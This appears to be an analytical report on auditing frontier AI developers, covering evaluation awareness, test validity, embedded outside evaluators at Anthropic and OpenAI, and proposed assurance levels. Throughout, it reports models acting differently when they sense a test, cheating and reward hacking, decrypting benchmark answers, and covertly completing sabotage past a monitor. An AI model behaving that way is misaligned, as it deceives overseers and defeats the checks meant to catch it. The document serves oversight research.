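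For the newest card, on Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator used interpretability tools to review each transcript, and an AI judge scored signs of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that the awareness shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the LessWrong post that reports these figures, argues that the card's wording leaves the true frequency unclear and that the card barely estimates how awareness changes behaviour. The second criticism matters more for an audit, because awareness would be harmless if the model acted the same way without it.

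Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested is the most direct way to check whether that awareness changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that when Anthropic did this, the model cooperated more with misuse but showed little change in deception or power-seeking. In June, Anthropic wrote of a later model, Sonnet 5, that awareness had produced "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

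Experiments on other models and behaviours have had mixed results. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models favour their own survival. Suppressing a Llama-based model's awareness of being tested left its self-preservation score almost unchanged, while inducing that awareness cut the score from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. The model had rarely mentioned tests to begin with, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. The drop shows that the same model can score much better when it recognises the test.

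In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one sentence that told Fable 5.2 the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but any auditor with chat access could repeat the check.

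Attempts to suppress a model's awareness of being tested can fail without anyone noticing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model. Steering the model's activations reduced the marker less than the best prompts did. If behaviour stays the same after an attempt at suppression, the auditor must therefore check that the awareness went away.

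All this undermines an assumption auditors seldom have to state, that an item behaves the same whether or not someone is inspecting it. ABC's invoices stay the same when the auditor opens the file. Suppose a model fails in 2 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never fails in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the rate in real use, and running more tests will make that measurement more precise without correcting the error.

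Tests can also overstate the danger a model poses in real use. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 internally treated a scenario as a fake test of whether it would refuse a request, and complied anyway. These cases may overstate the danger, but they are still worrying because a model could mistake a real situation for a fake one.

Models may also react to the auditor. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do.

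### Whether a test measures the risk it is named after

A test may measure the wrong thing even if the model behaves naturally throughout. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Doing this takes skill, but not the skill at finding information that BrowseComp is meant to measure.

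Shortcuts in grading can cause the same problem. To measure whether a model would explain how to make chlorine gas, Jones and colleagues sometimes checked only whether its answer contained the word "bleach". A safety warning about bleach would also have counted. This check was reasonable for testing a forecasting method on thousands of answers, but an auditor would need to read a sample of the answers before using the count as a measure of danger.

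Other tests use simulated people in place of real ones. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a campaign to influence opinion, and the model scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy and the targets were simulated. Both objections are sound, but they would apply equally to a reassuring score, and here the company could set aside an unwelcome result on a test it had chosen. An auditor should ask for such objections before anyone sees the score.

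A test can also be too easy to show a model's limits. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. An auditor can't cite results from these tasks alone as evidence that a dangerous ability is absent.

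A valid measure of one kind of cheating may not apply to other kinds. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the traps in a benchmark that peralice's team was developing, but it exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. A company that reported only the trap results would give a misleading picture of how the model cheats in general, even though those results were accurate.

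### How updates make results stale

The system card for Fable 5, which was released in June 2026, announced a safeguard that would sometimes alter users' requests or steer the model's answers without telling them, to avoid helping to develop frontier models. After an angry reaction, Anthropic replaced the safeguard within 48 hours of the release with a visible switch to an older model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The weights could have stayed the same, but an auditor's test of how Fable 5 handled such requests would have been out of date before most readers saw it.

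Results can also be old by the time they are published. On November 9, METR (2026) published observations of Mythos 5.2 that were dated September 23 and based on an early version of the model. By then, METR had published a broader assessment that drew on much more internal information. It told readers all of this so they could judge how much weight to give the older observations.

Releases now follow one another quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 on September 22 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and the 5.2 models arrived in November. An update does not necessarily invalidate every earlier result. A cheaper way of running the same weights may leave a test of biological knowledge valid, whereas new tools could make the same knowledge more dangerous. Findings should therefore expire when stated conditions change, as Brundage and colleagues propose, rather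 than after a fixed number of months.

### Evidence from inside the model and from real use

White-box methods can reveal awareness of being tested that a model never expresses. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 spent many months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well and nobody mentioned grading, yet the internal readouts described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". An auditor who saw only the chat would have taken it as good evidence of how the model behaves in real use. But the readouts came from an early version of the model, and mostly from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common the problem is.

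Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting of a test and covers far more interactions. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should rest less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. In Krywko's article, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, likewise wants auditors to sample the model when it doesn't detect an observer. Steinhardt objects that sampling past interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. This objection is decisive for irreversible harms, such as the release of a pathogen, because the first failure may be catastrophic.

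Monitors also miss things. Anthropic's monitor found no sandbagging or long-term deception by Mythos 5.1, but the same system card gives a rough idea of what it could overlook. In a test called LinuxArena, the model had to do a normal computing job while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Another Claude model watched for the harmful task, using the same prompt Anthropic uses to monitor internal use. In its most successful setting, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task in about half its attempts, and did so undetected in about 22 percent of all attempts, so the monitor missed roughly two fifths of the completed sabotage. The conditions were deliberately hard, with instructions Anthropic had optimised for stealth. Even so, a report that a monitor found nothing is more useful if it includes the monitor's miss rate.

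Developers can also make their tests more realistic. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and acknowledged that its testing still had limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives dates for what it covers and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Readers can use a statement like this to judge when to stop relying on the evidence, although it doesn't fix the evidence itself.

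### What an evidence standard should demand

Auditors should report the number of independent tests, the highest failure rate plausible given the results, and how many failures that rate would produce at the model's actual volume of use. "No failures in 3,000 tests" would then appear beside "up to 100,000 failures a day". Readers also need to know how closely the tests resemble real use and how often the grader makes mistakes.

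An audit standard should require auditors to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, as well as how often it recognises one. The auditor would repeat the most important tests with evaluation awareness suppressed, and again with it induced, and confirm that each intervention worked. If the results differ greatly, the original test can't support a conclusion about how the model behaves in use, even if the model passed.

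Before running a test, the auditor should write down which risk it measures, how a dangerous model could still score well, and the threshold, which Bogen recommends setting in advance. The conclusion should list the changes that would make it invalid, and continuous auditing would help catch them.

Under these rules, auditors would often be unable to give reasonable assurance about catastrophic misuse from tests of the model alone. Testing each safeguard separately may let them give more assurance. Suppose tests show that the model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, a filter misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those answers, and a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10 of the rest. Multiplying these rates gives fewer than one undetected failure in a million harmful requests. Establishing the three limits with 95 percent confidence each takes about 3,000, 300 and 30 tests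 without a failure, compared with three million to establish the combined rate directly. The confidence that all three limits hold is then at least 85 percent.

The second and third rates must be measured on the cases that got past the earlier safeguards, because a trick that works on the model may also work on a filter or monitor built on a similar model. If the filter misses half of the answers that such tricks produce, and the monitor misses half of the answers that get past the filter, the combined rate is 1 in 4,000.

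## Outside evaluators at AI companies: from short tests to embedded staff

Outside evaluators must work with a developer's own systems to measure how often a model's filters and monitors fail, and developers have mostly decided for themselves whom to let in. They began by giving evaluators access to a model for a few weeks before its release. In 2025 Anthropic let an outside group review its written argument that a model was safe, and since the second half of 2026 evaluators have worked inside the company. OpenAI has agreed to similar but narrower arrangements. Evaluators now see far more than before, but they can't always publish what they see.

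### Tests before release

*Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, by the non-profit METR, lists the tests METR has run since March 2023, when it examined GPT-4 and an early Claude. METR ran most of them in partnership with the developer. The exceptions include DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that METR could test without permission because anyone can download it. METR accepts no payment for this work, but the companies give it free access to their models.

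Other testers had similar arrangements. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI named the US and UK governments' AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of cyberattack skills, laboratory planning, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods.

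METR received a version of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release but had GPT-5 for four weeks, which just meets the EU code of practice's minimum of 20 working days. Evaluators need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance, so a hurried test tends to understate the model's abilities. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR raised this problem about its tests of o3 and o4-mini in 2025 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

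Developers also had some control over what the reports said. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The same terms applied when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, although OpenAI supplied the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails. METR's GPT-5 report left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of what OpenAI had told METR. METR's Sato listed these omissions publicly and wrote that none had affected the conclusions.

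A test can't reveal everything about how a developer trained a model, however long it lasts. METR therefore introduced an assurance checklist in its GPT-5 evaluation, which asks the developer to confirm facts that the evaluator can't observe. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. Accountants also collect written statements from a company's managers, such as confirmation that they have disclosed all its debts, but accountants can check this against bank records. METR had no comparable records for most of what OpenAI told it.

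Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that giving evaluators more time with a finished model would not be enough, because that would still leave out the risks of internal use before release. Apollo stands to gain business from this argument, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted much of it.

### The review of Anthropic's sabotage report

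The nearest thing to an audit in this early period is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had written a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, which it defined as a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR had to judge a claim the company had made about itself, as ABC's auditor judges the managers' accounts, whereas a pre-release test produces a measurement.

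In its report, Anthropic considered nine routes to sabotage, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of its successors, or copying itself to an outside computer. Anthropic argued that all nine were unlikely because Opus 4 often failed at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

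METR began work on August 20, 2025, and published its review on October 28. It read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist. METR then asked to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, which is a good way to catch false statements. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account broadly matched the company's.

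Anthropic had to correct one of its answers. It had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to look for bad intentions, and a model that loses reward for writing "I will cheat" may learn to cheat without writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's question improved the evidence, but METR still depended on Anthropic to search its own records and report honestly what it found.

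METR graded its objections by severity, much as an accountant considers materiality. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant one created real uncertainty about a supporting claim, and a critical one would probably overturn the conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, nine minor and three significant issues remained, and none was critical.

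The three significant issues were:

- The model might pursue bad goals without ever mentioning them in its written reasoning, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so.
- Evaluation awareness might have distorted Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour more than the company allowed for.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data.

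METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. That was reasonable in 2025, but the same objections would matter more for a stronger model.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had withheld from the public, comparing the redacted and unredacted versions, and found the cuts justified. The only cuts that mattered to its assessment were estimates of the computing used to train Opus 4 and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information before publication but made no changes.

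This exercise still differed from a full audit in several ways. Nobody had defined "very low", so METR had no threshold to compare the risk with. A few of its staff had commented informally on early drafts of the report they later reviewed. Opus 4 had also been released in May, so an unfavourable conclusion could not have delayed it.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly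 speed up research before it could automate all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field. If METR had said only that it agreed, readers wouldn't have known that it found the report's evidence insufficient. Similarly, ABC's sales figure might be correct even though its ledger was a mess, and the bank would want to know about the ledger because next year's figure will come from it. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see which faults the company had to fix.

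METR also began to look beyond single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the report, the four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

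### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. The six evaluators have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but the company can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

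The first results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The news site Bot Mutiny summarised the work in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing, benchmark results and AI use.

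METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, an index of benchmark scores, gave an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

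Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table describing the kinds of evidence redacted, which included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving. The redactions in the 2025 review had been small. Deeper access this time brought METR closer to the company's most valuable secrets, so it could publish a smaller share of what it saw.

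ABC's bank never sees the invoices either, but it can rely on the standards the auditor had to follow. For a listed company, an oversight board can also inspect the auditor's files. No such body inspects METR's work, so readers have to rely on METR's reputation.

METR's second publication that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what outside evaluators can contribute when they read the private evidence. They agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic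 thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was literally accurate, but only someone who had read both versions could tell how close the estimate was to 2.

METR also disclosed weaknesses in its position. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

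It took no payment from Anthropic, which removes the most familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic does pay Accenture, the consulting firm it has engaged as another evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to want a good relationship with a leading developer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In the environmental audit trial, auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them, which suggests that Anthropic is right.

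### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16. OpenAI and each evaluator agreed a scope in advance. The evaluators write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes several of the scopes:

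| Evaluator | Main question | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and what did existing checks miss? | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
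| Goodfire | What can a model's internal activity reveal during training? | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The first three resemble parts of an audit, but Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a different role. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside work that tests a developer's safety conclusions from work that supplements the developer's expertise, and Goodfire's assignment is closer to the second. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

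Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the individual evaluators and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

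Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about any such model. If the evaluators found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. This restriction works against the purpose of embedding evaluators, because the risk from unreleased models was one of the main reasons for moving beyond tests of finished products. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, but a rule that let evaluators report that a fault exists and how severe it is, without describing the model, would protect most of them.

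Apollo accepted an unusual condition that it may publish information from interviews with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. The condition protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence most likely to contradict its official account. In a financial audit, managers who refuse to confirm important facts in writing usually don't receive a clean opinion.

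Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo has already used that right. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. This time, the public learned of the problem before Apollo had written its report.

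In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots fall short of that promise. Transluce's description of its access as "not comparable" to an employee's supports his argument. Transluce expects to do a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

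The four pilots have not yet produced any findings, but an earlier exercise did. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes. Under the EU's platform rules, OpenAI would have had to answer each recommendation in a formal follow-up report.

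### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

When Amodei promised to embed evaluators, he cited the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks. Like those supervisors, evaluators who spend months inside a company can notice things that aren't in any document, but the two jobs are otherwise very different.

US law allows federal examiners to inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The regulator can fine the bank, order it to stop a dangerous practice or remove the people responsible. A bank can't cancel a line of inquiry halfway through, as Anthropic did with METR's check on computing. National banks also pay for their regulator through compulsory fees, and senior examiners who leave the agency must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators also include cooling-off periods, but OpenAI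 helped write the agreement that set them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, mainly because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Accountants with comparable personal ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote in September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's November reports were more critical of the company than this argument would predict. Even so, Anthropic could end the arrangement next year unless lawmakers require embedded auditors, as some bills propose.

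Bank examiners publish much less than METR. Their reports on individual banks are confidential, but this matters less because the regulator can act on them directly. METR can only inform the public and try to persuade the company, so when Anthropic redacts METR's evidence, it weakens the one form of pressure METR has.

### The European duty to use outside evaluators

European law comes closer to granting an examiner's powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The code of practice that accompanies the Act makes outside evaluation the default. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the law, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company's account of how it complies.

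A developer that has signed must have qualified, independent evaluators test any model that could pose a "systemic risk", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The developer is exempt if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find suitable ones. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

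The first exemption is sensible, since few people would gain from a complete new evaluation of a model that had barely changed, but someone has to judge how similar the two models are. METR needed confidential details to decide whether Anthropic's argument about Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1. A developer that relies on the exemption makes this judgment itself, at least at first. The second exemption reflects a shortage of skilled evaluators, but it could also reward a developer for offering terms that good evaluators would refuse, so the Commission should ask to see those terms.

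The code requires less of evaluators than the new arrangements do. Testing a model for a few weeks could satisfy it, whereas METR and Apollo are also examining training, monitoring and the company's reasoning. But a developer can end a pilot more easily than it can drop its duties under European law.

### Which parts of an audit are in place

METR's reviews already contain much of what ABC's lender would look for. An outsider examines a stated claim, obtains confidential evidence, grades each problem by seriousness, and publishes a conclusion with its limitations. Evaluators have also become better at disclosing their working conditions. Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If the other evaluators did the same, readers could easily see which developer had offered the worst terms.

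An auditing standard needs rules on how much evidence is enough, as well as rules on evaluators' working conditions. METR interviewed one employee in 2025 and held about 15 interviews in 2026, and it relied only on its own judgement to set both numbers. METR also does not give its conclusions a defined level of assurance, such as "reasonable" or "limited", although Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale for this. When METR says it agrees with Anthropic, a reader has to study the whole review to learn how strongly.

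The criteria are the weakest part. Anthropic chose the claim that METR reviewed in 2025, and it also wrote the early-warning threshold that its models may have crossed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the evaluator lists four claims that every developer should be able to make, and its pilot at OpenAI is built around them:

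1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke the model into attempting it.
3. The model has never attempted it while working inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about doing so, the developer would notice.

These are better criteria than a claim that risk is "very low", because one confirmed incident would disprove the third claim. They also come from an evaluator, so a developer can't tailor them to its own results. But a company that hardly monitors its models can make the third claim most easily, since it will have recorded no attempts. To use that claim as a criterion, an auditor would need a rule for how much of the model's internal work the company must monitor and how many planted attempts its monitors must catch.

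## A proposed scale of assurance for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The lowest level involves a few weeks of testing on one system. At the highest, the conclusion should hold even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. The paper is the fullest attempt so far to adapt auditing to frontier developers, and the audit it describes covers much more than a model.

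### Auditing the whole company

In the paper's definition of a frontier AI audit, an outsider verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep but secure access to non-public information. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report was mostly verification, whereas evaluation would include judging Anthropic's safeguards against an outside standard.

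The audit should cover four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks or the development of weapons.
- Unintended behaviour, from an AI agent that permanently deletes important files to a system that resists human control.
- Failures of information security, including theft of the model's weights and sabotage of the model.
- "Emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm.

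Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The list covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm, such as invented citations in a book. Past incidents can't show whether the list covers harms that have not happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. The paper found that the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not include the social category, so a company could comply with both laws while its chatbot made users dependent on it.

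Auditing the whole company guards against what the paper calls an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the danger the company poses. For example, an auditor may test the public version of a model and miss an internal version with fewer restrictions. The same model weights can become more dangerous when the company connects a new tool or relaxes a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions together.

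The audit covers computing hardware as well as software and management, because training and running a model both use chips. If a company can't explain what a large share of its chips are doing, it may have an undisclosed model or may not understand its own operations.

Such a broad audit could produce a vague conclusion, and older audit systems suggest that auditors do better with specific questions. The paper partly avoids this problem by allowing an audit to focus on one system or claim if the auditor explains how the finding relates to the rest of the company.

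### One claim at four levels

| Level | Assurance | Duration | Estimated cost | When the paper expected it to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

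The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the 2027 dates assume large investments starting soon after January 2026.

To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer claims that a filter against requests for help with biological weapons covers every deployed copy of its model. It lists 400 copies, some on its own website, some in partners' data centres and some on systems that only its staff use. (All figures in this example are invented.)

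At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system. The auditor can question several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, and switch filters on and off. The company supplies an organisation chart, a limited set of documents, and written statements about matters the auditor can't observe. The auditor's tests show that the filter on the public website blocks dangerous requests, but the auditor relies on the company's statement that the other copies have the same filter. If an engineer had forgotten to install it for one partner and the company didn't know, the auditor would miss the mistake. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

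An AAL-2 auditor has months and relies mainly on direct evidence. The company provides samples of its logs, records of how it allocates computing power, release checklists and information on past incidents. The auditor also interviews staff in several departments to learn whether they follow the written procedures. The auditor could inspect 40 of the 400 copies, chosen at random. This would probably reveal widespread carelessness but miss a single exception. If 20 copies lack the filter, there is about a 12 percent chance that the sample contains none of them. If only one copy lacks it, the chance that the sample misses it is 90 percent.

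The AAL-2 auditor also assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The company could keep a copy out of the sample by leaving it off its list, or install the missing filters just before an inspection. Auditors at this level compare statistical signatures in the outputs to check that they tested the model that customers use. But researchers have barely studied whether outsiders can reliably detect changes to a filter or to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. The auditor would therefore have to check the filter separately on each sampled copy.

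At AAL-3, auditors can examine everything the company does, including the weights, training data, and internal messages about safety, and can pursue any concern. The lead auditor stays for years. Automated monitoring could alert auditors whenever someone turned off a filter. Auditors would look for copies missing from the list by using compute accounting, which compares the work the company's chips could have done with the work the company has declared.

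Suppose the chips supply 10 million chip-hours in a month and the declared work accounts for 9.9 million. A copy of the model running on eight chips uses about 5,800 chip-hours a month, so the unexplained 100,000 chip-hours could hide 17 unfiltered copies. A major training run would need far more, so compute accounting is better at exposing secret training than secret copies. The paper's example of an AAL-3 conclusion rules out only undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

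An AAL-3 auditor still has to trust the monitoring system. A company could escape detection if it had tampered with that system, if several parties colluded, or if someone had compromised the chips before delivery.

AAL-4 is designed for a company that has ample resources and will exploit any opportunity to cheat. Each chip would use hardware attestation, a cryptographically signed report of the software it is running, to show that it had loaded the filter along with the model. Several independently selected teams would make unannounced inspections, try to defeat the verification system, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn rewards for reporting undeclared computing power. The company would need an unanticipated evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography to run an unfiltered copy undetected. The paper borrows this level of confidence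 from arms control and suggests that an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might require it.

AAL-4 could make it almost certain that the filter runs on every copy, but not that it blocks every dangerous request. The auditor would still need to attack the filter and estimate how often it fails, which is difficult when failures are rare.

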